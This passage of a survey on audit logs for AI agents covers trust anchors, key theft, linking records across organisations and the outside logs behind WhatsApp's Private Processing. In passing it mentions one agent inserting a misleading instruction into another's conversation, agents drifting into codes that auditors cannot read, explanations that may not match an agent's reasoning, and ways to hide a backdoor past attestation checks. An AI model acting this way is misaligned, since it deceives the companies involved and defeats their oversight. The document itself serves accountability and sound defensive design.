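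Suppose the service records its list of anchors as entry 2. At entry 900 it records a new list that includes the false key, at entry 901 it registers the forged statement, and at entry 902 it restores the old list. An auditor who replays the log sees the key appear and disappear, and can ask the bank whether it was genuine. If the service leaves out entries 900 and 902, the auditor finds that the signature on the forged statement doesn't lead to any anchor on the list in force at the time. The service cannot insert the missing entries later without breaking the consistency proof from an earlier checkpoint.

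This only detects the fraud afterwards. The forged statement has a valid receipt, and an insurer that checks nothing else will accept it. The auditor must also see the same log as everyone else, so the service's checkpoints still need witnesses.

A trust anchor is harder to audit when it is a link to an outside identity provider, because the provider may change its keys without changing the link. The service therefore has to save the keys it used. The first list of anchors is also hard to audit, because there is no earlier entry to check it against. The service may build this list into its software, accept the first policy statement without checks, or let an administrator set the list. Birkholz and colleagues prefer methods that rely only on registered statements, since auditors can follow those in the log. Whichever method the service uses, the auditor needs an outside reason to accept the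 first list.

### Certificate authorities without a common root

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a federation for AI agents that has no common root. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners.

An agent's certificate contains the agent's organisation and role, the issuer and its signature, the validity dates and a hash of the agent's public key. The receiving organisation checks that the issuer belongs to the organisation named in the certificate. If the vendor's authority issues a certificate for one of the bank's agents, partners reject it even though the vendor is a member and the signature is genuine. Every check therefore applies the limit on names that an OpenID anchor may set for its members.

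Nguyen and Husain wrote the checking program in about 350 lines of Python and tested it in a simulation of eight organisations. They ran the attacks on five AI models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. The attacks below are the ones that concern certificates and partners:

| Attack | Stopped before the certificate checks | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate from an authority outside the federation | 56% | 100% |
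| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Member's authority vouches for another organisation | 75% | 100% |
| Compromised partner whose access has been withdrawn | 37% | 93% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%. That rise also reflects other safeguards, such as checks on the agent's model and instructions. Adding the certificate checks raised the share from 49% to 61%. Some of the figures behind these totals are inferred from how the checks work, but for the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The figures before the checks are fairly high because the AI models often refused the request themselves.

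All the checks on a request with one database access took about 174 microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how independent organisations would manage their keys. All eight simulated organisations ran in a single process on one computer, the attacks involved only two of them, and the simulation checked certificates only when a request first entered the federation. The expiry date was also outside the signed part of the certificate, so someone able to alter the certificate could postpone its expiry. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment should sign the date too.

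Each organisation signs its log with the same key it uses to certify its agents, which is a more serious weakness for audit records. Anyone who steals that key can create false agents and write a false history of what they did. Nguyen and Husain suggest external anchoring and independent witnesses as possible remedies, but built neither. Separate keys, like those in the OpenID example, would also limit the damage from a single theft.

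### When a key is stolen, replaced or withdrawn

#### Planned replacement

Hedberg and colleagues describe how an anchor should change its key. The anchor publishes the new key beside the old one and keeps signing with the old one until members have had time to fetch the new one. Then it switches to the new key and later removes the old one. They also recommend a second, independent way to obtain the anchor's keys. If the two sources still disagree after another download, something is wrong.

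A bank can replace its federation key in much the same way, but the association has to confirm the new key before the bank starts using it. The bank can replace its log key by issuing a new statement about itself. Its witnesses must then update the key they hold for the log.

#### Theft

Suppose a thief copies the bank's federation key on Monday and the bank discovers this on Wednesday. The thief can use the stolen key to sign a statement that names a false log key. The association replaces the bank's key in its records that day, but an earlier statement confirming the stolen key may still be valid. The OpenID specification relies on members rechecking chains often, so it has no standard process for cancelling such a statement, but a federation can add its own.

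A sample statement in the specification is valid for seven days. If the association issued its last statement about the old key on Tuesday, a verifier that relies on a stored copy could accept the thief's chain until the following Tuesday, eight days after the theft. If statements lasted one day, the thief would have until Thursday at the latest. Shorter lifetimes reduce the damage, but then a brief outage at the association can leave every bank below it without a valid chain.

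A thief who takes only the log key can sign false checkpoints. Honest witnesses will refuse any that rewrite earlier records, although the thief may still be able to add false new records.

In a federation without a root, the bank has to warn every partner directly. Under Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation keeps its own list of withdrawn identities, so a partner that misses the warning will keep accepting the stolen key. Nguyen and Husain left key replacement out of the design and did not measure how long recovery would take.

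#### Old records

When a bank leaves the federation or is expelled, its chain expires. Its old records should remain verifiable, because the key was valid when the bank signed them. The OpenID specification lets members publish a signed list of their former federation keys, with expiry dates and the reason for any early withdrawal. An auditor who opens a 2026 record in 2033 also needs to know which log key the bank used in 2026.

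The bank can prepare for this by storing the whole trust chain with the record. The chain should include the log key itself, since a link to the key may stop working. The bank should then have an outside service timestamp the record and chain together while all the keys are still valid. The auditor in 2033 checks the chain as of the date of that timestamp, because an ordinary check would reject the expired statements.

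The timestamp also protects against later theft of the federation key. Someone who steals the old key in 2030 could sign a statement dated 2026 that names a false log key and combine it with the association's genuine statement from that year. The forged chain would look valid but have no timestamp from 2026.

The bank itself might abuse the rules on stolen keys by claiming, when an old record became embarrassing, that a thief had copied its key before the record was signed. The specification lets a member mark a key as compromised even after it has expired, and the member publishes its own key history. An outside log cannot establish whether the theft happened, but it can show when the bank first reported it, and a report that first appears after a lawsuit begins deserves suspicion.

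#### A stolen root and a stolen member key

| | Stolen common root | Stolen member key |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the thief can impersonate | Any member, or an organisation that does not exist | That member and its agents |
| Who must act | Every verifier needs a new root key, and every member needs new certificates or statements | The body above the member, or each of its partners, must stop accepting one key |
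| Which old records come into doubt | Those of all members, unless anchored before the theft | Those of one member, unless anchored before the theft |

The association's key falls between the two. A thief could use it to impersonate any bank below the association, but the anchor's limits would stop the thief from vouching for a hospital.

As a rough estimate of the risk from a stolen root key, suppose a federation has eight members and every key, including the root, has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The members' keys together would expose an average of 0.08 organisations a year (8 × 1% × 1). The root alone would add the same expected damage (1 × 1% × 8), but its theft would expose all eight members at once. The root's holder can reduce the risk by keeping the key offline and using it rarely, which is easier if the root signs only for a few intermediate bodies.

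If the insurer learns the keys of all seven of its witnesses through one anchor, a thief who steals that anchor's key can also invent seven witnesses and supply all the cosignatures the insurer demands. The insurer can prevent this by getting the witnesses' keys from a separate source, or by accepting a witness only if two independent anchors confirm its key.

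## Linking the records of AI agents from several organisations

Companies that accept one another's keys can still end up with logs that contradict each other. Suppose company A's purchasing agent orders office chairs through company B's sales agent and pays with a tool that company C runs. Afterwards the three logs disagree:

| | Company A's log | Company B's log | Company C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
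| Order, 10:00 | 100 chairs for $8,000 | 120 chairs for $9,600 | Nothing |
| Payment, 10:05 | $8,000 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Spending limit of A's agent | $8,000 since 9:50 | Nothing | $10,000 |
| Cancellation, 10:30 | Sent to B | Nothing | Nothing |

A and B also both logged "delivery: 12 June", but A expected the chairs to arrive that day, while B planned to send them out then.

Even if every entry has a valid signature and inclusion proof, these only show that each company has left its own log unaltered. To find out what happened, an auditor has to match entries across the logs and work out which company could have known each fact.

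### Each party records its own part

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and outside services each record their own behaviour, so that nobody has to rely on one central observer. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF. This one is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. The May 2026 version expired on 19 November.

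The draft has four types of record:

| Type | What it covers | Example from the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | A's manager asks for 100 chairs |
| Action | Calls to tools and services, recorded where they take effect | C's tool pays $9,600 |
| Delegation | Who gives authority to whom, and within what limits | The manager lets the agent buy furniture for A |
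| Authorisation transition | Changes of permission, such as a new approval or a withdrawal | The manager lowers the limit from $10,000 to $8,000 |

All records of one task share a trace identifier, and each record contains the identifier of the record that led to it. When A's agent calls C's tool, it sends these identifiers with the request, for example in the access token that proves its permission, and C copies them into its own record. An auditor can then collect all records with the same trace identifier and follow the links from the payment back to the order and then to the manager's instruction. No central service has to match the records, but the method fails if one company drops the identifiers.

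C's record should describe the request as C received it, rather than as A's agent reported it. C's log is then better evidence than A's of the amount A's agent asked to pay. The permission records, read in order, show what limit A had set at 10:05.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz also want a separate auditing service to collect and sign the records, because an agent's own records cannot convince an outsider. They allow the agent and the service to run on the same computer, but then an outside log has to make up for the lost independence.

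The shared identifiers could also reveal to C who took part in the task before C did and roughly how large the task was. A can replace the list of earlier participants with a code that only A can translate. An auditor would then need A's help to read the full chain, which is a problem if A is the company under suspicion.

#### Attestation and transparency

Kuehlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation, which concerns whether a record is authentic, from transparency, which concerns whether it existed as claimed. For attestation, the producer signs the record and may add evidence of which software was running and how it was configured. For transparency, an outside service logs the record and returns a receipt.

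Suppose A registers its record of an $8,000 order at 10:01. The receipt shows that A did not invent this version after the dispute began, but not that A's agent sent the same version to B. With attestation, A could also show that its approved purchasing software produced the record, though approved software can still log the wrong amount.

Companies that worry about a compromised transparency service should register their records with several services and check that the results agree. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles. If B leaves A's cancellation out of its log, nothing in the design forces B to add it.

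The draft leaves the exact formats to later specifications, and the field names in its sample records are placeholders. Its main candidate format for conversations between users and agents is one that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele propose in another draft.

### A chain for each agent

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives a much more exact format. SCITT is the IETF's name for its work on transparency services, and a profile adapts a general standard to one use. This document is also an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and its April 2026 version expired on 15 October.

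Emirdag requires exactly one record for every "material action", which is an action that does at least one of the following:

- transfers money or financial instruments, or authorises or confirms a transfer;
- creates, changes or ends a contract;
- reads, changes or sends regulated data;
- produces a decision that materially affects someone's rights or interests;
- commits an outside system to something that is hard to undo.

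A's agent therefore needs one record for the order and another for the payment. Browsing B's catalogue probably needs no record, although Emirdag recommends recording any autonomous action whose effects outsiders can observe.

Each record contains hashes of what the agent received and produced, a list of its tool calls, and the time of the action. The records form a hash chain whose links also cover the time and the agent's identifier:

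content hash = SHA-256(record)

chain hash of record *n* = SHA-256(content hash, chain hash of record *n* − 1, time of the action, agent's identifier)

The first record uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous chain hash. The inputs to the second formula are in a signed header outside the main record, so an auditor can check which agent acted, when and in what order without reading the main record. The header also contains a sequence number, which must rise by one with each record.

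#### Operator and custodian

The agent operator, the company that runs the agent, signs the records. An independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service, which checks that each new record continues the chain, stores it and returns a receipt. Emirdag considers the protection void if one organisation does both jobs. If the operator and custodian are separate but collude, they can invent or remove records, and a verifier that relies only on the custodian's receipts will not notice.

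Checking an old record against a recent chain hash means working through every header in between. A Merkle inclusion proof avoids this, so Emirdag is too generous in describing the chain hash in a receipt as giving the same structural guarantee. Emirdag's draft also requires the custodian to show everyone the same history, but it assumes the custodian is honest and does not explain how anyone would check.

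#### The cost of writing in sequence

An operator cannot finish record 42 until it has finished and signed record 41, because record 42 depends on record 41's chain hash. Separate agents have separate chains, so they do not delay each other. But Emirdag gives one identifier to a whole deployment, so if A runs 200 copies of its purchasing agent as one deployment, they all share a chain and can delay each other.

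The draft allows two ways of keeping the records in order. The custodian can assign the sequence numbers, but then each record can't be sent until the custodian has replied to the previous one. If a reply takes 50 milliseconds, the 200 copies can together record at most 20 actions a second, which is enough for buying chairs but could be too slow for trading shares. Alternatively, A can put the records in a queue, number and sign them itself, and send them on. This avoids waiting for the network, but every copy then depends on the same queue.

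Outages cause a further problem because the custodian must reject any record that the operator captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it, and the draft makes no exception for when the custodian is offline. After a ten-minute outage, the oldest records in A's queue would be too old to submit. Later records contain chain hashes that depend on them, so A would have to rebuild and re-sign part of the chain, even though the system is meant to show that nobody has rewritten the records.

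Each agent has its own chain, so the chains also cannot show whether A's agent acted before or after B's. The format has fields for a shared trace identifier and for the record that led to the current one, but both are optional, so the three companies would have to agree to fill them in.

### Evidence for a single message

An auditor may not be able to search three live logs years later. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) therefore proposes saving the evidence for each message in one bundle when an organisation processes the message. The bundle contains the signed message, an inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint. It may also contain a witness's cosignature, a consistency proof and signed statements that give the agent its authority.

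A program checks the bundle offline against a policy, which lists the checks that must succeed. A passing result supports a claim only if the policy included every check that the claim needs. For example, if the policy for the chair order does not require checking the agent's authority, a passing result can show that A's agent sent the order but not that A had authorised the agent to send it.

To prove that B received a message, A needs a statement signed by B. An entry in A's log is not enough, and neither is an automatic reply that the web request succeeded. In the design by Alshammari and Bahsi, B signs a statement that it has admitted this message for processing under a named version of its policy. The signed statement still does not prove that anyone at B read the message or acted on it.

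#### Damaged evidence and swapped evidence

Alshammari and Bahsi tested a prototype on 300 invented healthcare cases. Each case had a referral, an order for an MRI scan, the scan result and an insurance claim, giving 1,200 valid bundles. Checking a claim took a median of 930 milliseconds, including the time to start the program. A claim's bundle was about 7 kilobytes, or 12 with the bundle for the scan result it relied on.

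The program spent much of the checking time reading a log of past checkpoints from beginning to end. Without that step, the median time fell to 352 milliseconds. The checking time will grow with the log, so a company with years of checkpoints would need a faster method.

In a separate test, Alshammari and Bahsi made 17 faulty bundles, each by altering, misusing or removing one piece of evidence in a valid bundle. The program rejected all of them. Like the tamper trials of hash chains, such results mainly confirm that the code performs its checks.

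Each insurance claim referred to an earlier scan result. Alshammari and Bahsi left the signed claim unchanged but replaced the result the program would read with a different valid one from the same case and examination. The program accepted the wrong result in all 50 trials, and in another 50 in a follow-up. It had checked that the result was genuine, but not that it was the one the claim referred to.

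They fixed this by adding more information about the result to the signed claim, including its hash, its signer's key and its position in the log. The corrected program rejected all 200 wrong references in the next test.

The same problem could affect the chair order. Suppose A's agent signed an order for 120 chairs, dropped it, and then signed one for 100. If the payment request refers only to "order 17", and neither signed order contains that number, B could later present the order for 120 as order 17. B could not do this if the payment request contained the hash of the order for 100 chairs. The sample records by Kuehlewind and Birkholz use short identifiers for these links, so the later specifications would need to tie each identifier to the contents of one record.

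The prototype is weak evidence of how independent organisations would behave. The log and the witness had separate keys but the same administrator, and the witness signed checkpoints without checking that they extended earlier ones. The researchers reused the same few invented cases across many of the tests, so the counts do not give an error rate for real disputes.

### Rules to agree on beforehand

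*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) looks at the agreements that companies need around such records. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but the report does not commit the government to any policy.

Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for a case in which nobody can join the companies' records at the boundary between them. They recommend three shared controls:

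- **A shared identity system** links each agent to an organisation or person that other participants can verify.
- **A shared, tamper-evident log** lets participants check that no one else has altered the records.
- **Signed segments** commit each participant to its account of what its own agents did.

According to the report, a signature on a segment does not prove that the action happened, but it does stop a company from changing its account later without contradicting itself. The report's recommendation for a shared log adapts an idea from a standard that discusses it within one organisation. The report does not test the idea between companies.

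Two companies that use the same format may still interpret a field differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "deadline", and the delivery date of the chairs raises the same kind of problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that the companies define such terms in their agreement and decide in advance whose interpretation counts in a dispute.

Their example of an unauthorised purchase closely resembles the dispute over A's spending limit. A buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

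Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a structured message before either company is committed, and that a cooling-off period follow. If A's and B's agents had exchanged such confirmations, the companies could have noticed the difference between 100 and 120 chairs before C paid anyone. Preventing the mistake would have taken less work than reconstructing it. A cooling-off period is less practical for goods that a buyer needs within the hour.

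#### Keeping contradictory accounts

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) deals with accounts that still conflict. Its design begins with a fixed description of the task, the companies involved and the purpose of the evidence. Each company then adds signed statements to this description, and no company can overwrite another's. The design is conceptual, with no prototype or measurements.

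If B disputes A's account of the order, B adds a challenge that identifies the disputed statement, gives B's reasons and evidence, and asks for a remedy. A's statement stays in place. If the evidence does not settle the dispute, it remains marked unresolved until a person or institution named in the companies' agreement decides it.

This gives a more honest record than a system that must produce one official version. It also takes more preparation, because before the first order the companies must agree on whose signatures count, what happens during an outage and who decides disputes. For a single purchase of chairs, a marketplace would probably have to supply these rules for everyone.

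Li and Xia reserve this treatment for questions that meet three conditions: the answer depends on evidence or authority from more than one organisation, somebody must be able to check it without the producer controlling both the claim and the evidence, and the check must still work after a failure or during a dispute. The question of whether C should have accepted the payment request meets all three. Whether A's agent followed A's internal rules for choosing a supplier normally does not, so A's own log is enough.

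They also propose a way to test future systems, which nobody has yet reported using. In one test, a compromised company puts a valid signature on a false report, and an independent record contradicts the report. A system passes only if it declines to rely on the report. The 17 faulty bundles did not include a case like this. The correct answers for the tests must come from a source other than the system under test.

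### When no organisation sets the rules

So far A, B and C have had some agreement with one another. A's agent might instead find B's agent in a public directory and deal with it once. Reid and colleagues call this an open environment, where no authority can make everyone accept an identity system and agents cannot assume they share any rules.

A log entry helps assign responsibility only if somebody can connect the agent to an organisation. In an open environment, organisation B's agent can cheat organisation A and return the next day under a new name. Even if the agent's log is intact and every signature is valid, A still does not know whom to sue. One person can also easily create many identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

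Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free certificates. They see no organisation with both the standing and the funding to do the same for agents.

Withdrawing an identity is difficult as well, and the usual remedy of letting identities expire quickly does not suit agents that run for months.

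Agents may also drift from ordinary language when communicating with each other, because shorter codes are more efficient. The companies could then have complete, unaltered records of a conversation that no auditor can understand. Reid and colleagues treat this as a possible future problem. A company can require its own agent to add a readable explanation to each message, but the explanation may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

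A company that deals with strangers can still partly protect itself. It can give its agents identities under a voluntary standard, limit what they may spend with an unverified partner, and use only services that provide the checks it needs. Company A, for instance, could forbid its agent to pay any seller that cannot show a verified company identity, though this would exclude many honest sellers.

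### What the linked records settle

Suppose the three companies did agree on rules, linked their records and registered them outside as the events happened. An auditor who examines the chair order could then make progress on most of the disagreements:

| Disagreement | What the records can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 120 chairs | Which order A's agent signed | Why it differed from the manager's instruction |
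| $8,000 or $9,600 | The amount in the request that A's agent signed and C received | Why A logged a different amount |
| Limit of $8,000 or $10,000 | When A registered the lower limit, and which permission C accepted | Who bears the loss |
| Cancellation | That A's agent signed it, and when A registered it | Whether B received it |
| Delivery on 12 June | That both companies accepted the date | Whether it meant arrival or dispatch |

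If B can produce an order for 120 chairs signed by A's agent, and the payment request contains that order's hash, A cannot plausibly claim that its agent ordered 100. The agent may have ordered 120 by mistake, or because B's agent inserted a misleading instruction into the conversation. Interaction records from both sides might show which happened if they include the full exchange, but they cannot show what the manager meant by an ambiguous request.

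A and C can both be right about the spending limit. A's manager lowered it at 9:50, but the agent may still have held a permission for $10,000 that was valid until 11:00. C checked that permission and found it genuine. An auditor can confirm this sequence only if A registered the change before the payment. If A registered it at 10:40, the auditor could not tell whether A had backdated the change. Either way, the companies' agreement has to determine who pays when news of a change arrives too late. Li and Xia would have the companies write that rule before the first transaction.

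The cancellation is the hardest to resolve. A can prove that its agent wrote the message, but without B's signature it cannot prove that B received it. B may have ignored the message, or it may never have arrived. A could have reduced this risk by having its agent alert an employee whenever B failed to sign for a message within, say, five minutes. The employee could then have telephoned B at 10:35.

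C's record is credible evidence because C has no obvious reason to favour A or B. If B owned C, the two could agree on a false amount and register matching records at the time. A would then have to rely on evidence from outside B and C, such as its own bank statement.

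## AI services that already use outside logs

WhatsApp already uses an outside log whenever someone asks its AI to summarise private messages. Cloudflare keeps the log, which contains hashes of the software that handles the request. The designs for linking agents' records across companies are still drafts and prototypes.

### How WhatsApp uses the log

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Summarising them with a large AI model takes more computing power than a phone has, so the phone has to send them to servers run by Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes a system designed to keep Meta from reading them there. Since May 2026 Meta has also used the system for Incognito Chat, a private mode of its AI assistant.

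The servers process the messages inside a trusted execution environment, which the processor encrypts and isolates even from the server's owner. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key unique to the chip. A phone can use this signed report, called an attestation, to identify exactly which software is running.

The attestation would still be valid if Meta loaded a version of the software that copied every message. Meta therefore has to send the hash of each new version to Cloudflare before using it. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log and returns a signed, timestamped statement. Cloudflare sees only the hash, so it cannot judge whether the software is safe. But phones accept only versions with an entry in the log, which researchers can look up.

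Before sending any messages, the phone checks that:

1. the attestation contains a random number that the phone has just chosen, so it cannot be an old one;
2. the signature on it leads back to the root key of AMD, which makes the processors, and the processor's own software is recent enough;
3. the key for the encrypted connection matches the attestation, so only the attested software can read the messages;
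4. Cloudflare's signature on the software's hash is valid, belongs to the right section of the log and has not expired;
5. the software is not on the list of withdrawn versions, which Meta publishes every three hours.

The WhatsApp app has AMD's root key and Cloudflare's public key built in as trust anchors. If a server fails the phone's checks, the phone closes the connection without sending the user's data, according to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). The phone checks only the first server it reaches. That server makes similar checks on the servers that run the AI models before passing messages to them.

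The phone thus has the same power as a browser that rejects an unlogged certificate. But Chrome mostly checks other companies' certificates, whereas Meta writes the app that checks its own AI service. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, note that the app's source code is not public and that outsiders would need a lot of analysis to verify what it does.

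### What outsiders can inspect

Meta submits five kinds of material, which it calls artifacts. It lets eligible researchers inspect the software images, the lists of withdrawn versions and the identities of the servers' processors. The other two are the AI models and the system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model. Their hashes are public, but outside reviewers can see the contents only under a confidentiality agreement.

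An outsider can therefore tell that Meta has changed a prompt, but not whether the new prompt includes an instruction to omit certain topics from summaries. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing copies of the private material with a third party, which could show exactly what the servers had been running if a dispute arose.

The public part of the log may not always have worked. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that in May a security firm, Secorizon, examined 40 sections of the log. Thirty were still at their initial version, and nobody had set up the other ten. Meta says new software images come out about once a week, so a section in regular use should have been past its initial version. TechRepublic points out that the finding does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats. But phones would not have detected the problem, because they check Cloudflare's signature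 without looking up the log entry.

### What two security reviews found

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system in the first half of 2025, and both reports came out that August. Bakos Lang and colleagues, of NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on their review and made 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. Hess and colleagues, of Trail of Bits, spent 12 engineer-weeks and made 28 findings. Meta fully resolved 16 of those and partly resolved four. Six of the 28 concern the log or how outsiders can use it:

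| Problem | Severity | Status after fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Phones accepted entries from any section of the log | High | Resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the software images | High | Partly resolved |
| Servers started even if a model or prompt failed its check | Low | Resolved |
| Hashes of private folders left out the file names | Low | Unresolved |
| Entries never expired | Informational | Resolved |
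| Cloudflare and Meta could together rewrite the log | Informational | Unresolved |

#### Flaws in the checks

Cloudflare divides the log into sections called namespaces, some of them only for testing. Phones checked Cloudflare's signature but not the namespace. A dishonest engineer at Meta could therefore have registered malicious software in a test namespace that nobody monitored, then used it on real messages. Phones now reject entries from outside a set of trusted namespaces.

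Because entries never expired, an attacker could also have brought back an old version with a known security hole. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the same flaw and rated it a medium risk. When they retested the system in April 2025, every entry expired after 90 days. Hess and colleagues later reported a limit of three weeks for software images. Such short limits would not suit AI audit records.

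The servers check models and prompts against the log when they start. Hess and colleagues altered one of these files so that it no longer matched its hash. The check failed and printed an error, but the server started anyway, and a user could not have detected this. Meta has since changed the software so that a failed check stops the server from starting.

The flaw with file names has still not been fixed. Meta's hash for a folder of private files covers the contents of each file, in alphabetical order by name, but not the names. Suppose a folder holds one prompt for long chats and another for short ones. Without changing the folder's hash, an engineer could rename both files, keeping their order, so that the server used the short-chat prompt for long chats and ignored the other file.

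Reviewers might also pay little attention to a file that the server doesn't use, and an engineer could later rename it so that the server loads it as a model. Meta replied that private files cannot contain code that runs on the server. The Trail of Bits report lists this flaw as resolved in its summary but as unresolved in its detailed review of Meta's fixes. Anyone who hashes a folder of AI audit records could make the same mistake.

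#### Images that nobody outside can rebuild

A researcher can download a software image and confirm that its hash is in the log, but this does not reveal what the software does. To find out, the researcher would ideally read the source code, compile it and check that the result has the same hash. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not do this with Meta's images.

Hess and colleagues give an example of a change an engineer could hide. When a server starts, one program checks the hash of the next before running it. The engineer alters the first program so that it compares only four of the hash's 32 bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can generate variants of a malicious program until one matches. The altered checker behaves normally in tests, and its hash goes into the log like any other. Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone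 would ever discover such a change, even inside Meta.

Meta has since automated its image builds and begun recording where each component comes from. This makes it harder for one employee to secretly add something to them. But outsiders still could not fully rebuild the images after the fixes, so they could not rule out a backdoor by reading source code alone.

#### A log without a Merkle tree

The October 2026 edition of Meta's paper describes Cloudflare's log as append-only but notes that it is a "simple log" that does not use a Merkle tree. Outsiders therefore have no consistency proof to check that Cloudflare only adds to it.

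Cloudflare signs each numbered entry separately, with nothing to connect it to the one before. As Hess and colleagues explain, two researchers must therefore compare every entry to be sure that they have the same log. If Cloudflare showed them different hashes for entry 500, they would learn nothing about that difference by finding that entry 501 matched.

The reviewers recommended linking the entries in a hash chain first and moving to a Merkle tree later. They rated the problem as informational only because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of the review. Meta answered that an attack would need both companies, and promised that future versions would not require trust in any particular third party. Bakos Lang and colleagues also objected to Meta calling a mere signature an "inclusion proof".

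### Checking every update to WhatsApp's key directory

Cloudflare checks another WhatsApp system, the directory of users' public keys, more thoroughly. When Joe writes to Alice, his phone looks up her key there. If an attacker had replaced it, Joe would unknowingly encrypt his message for the attacker.

Meunier and Galicer explain how the audit works in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. WhatsApp keeps the directory as a tree of hashes and produces a new version at regular intervals. It sends Cloudflare each version's number, the previous root hash and the new one. Cloudflare checks that the numbers are consecutive and that it has not already seen a different version with the same number. It then adds the time and signs.

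In a separate step, Cloudflare fetches the updates and verifies that they lead correctly from the old tree to the new one. This takes much more computation, so it can happen later. Cloudflare marks the version as verified only after this second check succeeds. The proofs are public and contain hashes instead of phone numbers, so anyone can repeat the check.

Unlike the witnesses described earlier, Cloudflare signs before it has checked that the new tree extends the old one. A version that failed this check would already have Cloudflare's signature and would lack only the "verified" mark. Meunier and Galicer do not describe anything that would then stop phones from using it, so somebody would have to notice the missing mark and report it. Private Processing handles a failed check better because the phone does not connect. However, each version of the key directory is linked to the previous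 one, which is what Hess and colleagues wanted for the AI software log.

### Apple and Google

In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends data only to servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple also promised to publish the software images for researchers to inspect, normally within 90 days of logging them.

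Apple runs this log itself, whereas Meta uses Cloudflare. Without cosignatures from independent witnesses, users have to rely on Apple, or on researchers who compare what they have seen, to rule out a split view.

NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute. It concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data to outsiders or unexpected processing, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Independent witnesses could make it harder for Google to use a split view to hide such a decision.

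### Software records and behaviour records

The AI service logs described here record which software a company may run, and an attestation shows which version handled a particular request, but neither records what the AI decided or did.

If the bank ran its mortgage chatbot this way and saved the attestation from each conversation, it could show which software was running when the customer received the unsuitable recommendation. It could also show which model and prompts were in use, if the attestation covered them. The attestation would not show who had approved the model, or what the chatbot said, since the same model gives different answers to different customers.

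Private Processing deliberately keeps no record of conversations. If Incognito Chat gives someone dangerous advice, Meta has no copy to examine, and by default the messages also disappear from the user's phone. In April 2025 Meta promised an in-app log of the requests a user makes to Private Processing and the data shared with it. That log would be much closer to an AI audit record, but it would be kept in the user's app rather than in Cloudflare's log.

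Logging behaviour also takes far more records than logging software. If an assistant handles a million requests a day and its software changes weekly, one software entry covers seven million requests. A log of its behaviour would need at least seven million entries that week, many of them confidential. Somebody would have to store them and control who can read them.

Some research prototypes described earlier, such as *Agent Flight Recorder*, do record behaviour. A company could combine the two kinds of record by including the hash of the current attestation in each audit record and having independent witnesses cosign the log's checkpoints. An auditor could then connect an agent's payment to the exact software running at the time. The company would also have to keep the attestation itself and the software image. Meta's three-week expiry rule does not require keeping either.

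## Missing, false and confidential records

Suppose the bank anchors its log every few minutes, enough witnesses cosign each checkpoint, and the insurer has all the right keys. If one of the bank's agents refunds $450 to a customer and no record of the refund enters the log, every proof still verifies. The proofs would also verify if the bank logged a refund that never happened. Even a complete and truthful log can reveal private facts about the bank's customers through its hashes, size and timing.

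### Three kinds of missing record

Someone can remove an entry from the middle of a log, cut off its newest entries, or never record the action at all. The usual safeguards expose different cases:

| | Sequence numbers | Heartbeat entries held outside | The other party's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry removed from the middle | Leave a gap, unless the operator renumbers the rest | Contradict a renumbered log | Contains the action |
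| Log cut short at the end | Leave no gap | Contradict the shortened log | Contains the action |
| Action never recorded | Leave no gap | Continue as normal | Contains the action |

Sequence numbers work best when the operator has already deposited a checkpoint, because the operator can then no longer renumber the records that the checkpoint covers. Like the links of a hash chain, sequence numbers don't reveal whether records are missing from the end of the sequence.

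A crash can cut a log short. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether agents may use a tool and records each decision in a hash chain. In one test, the database reported each record as saved before writing it to disk. Shaw killed the database in each of five runs. Records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out were lost, at least one per run, but every chain still verified. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the chains with the clients' own lists of answers received.

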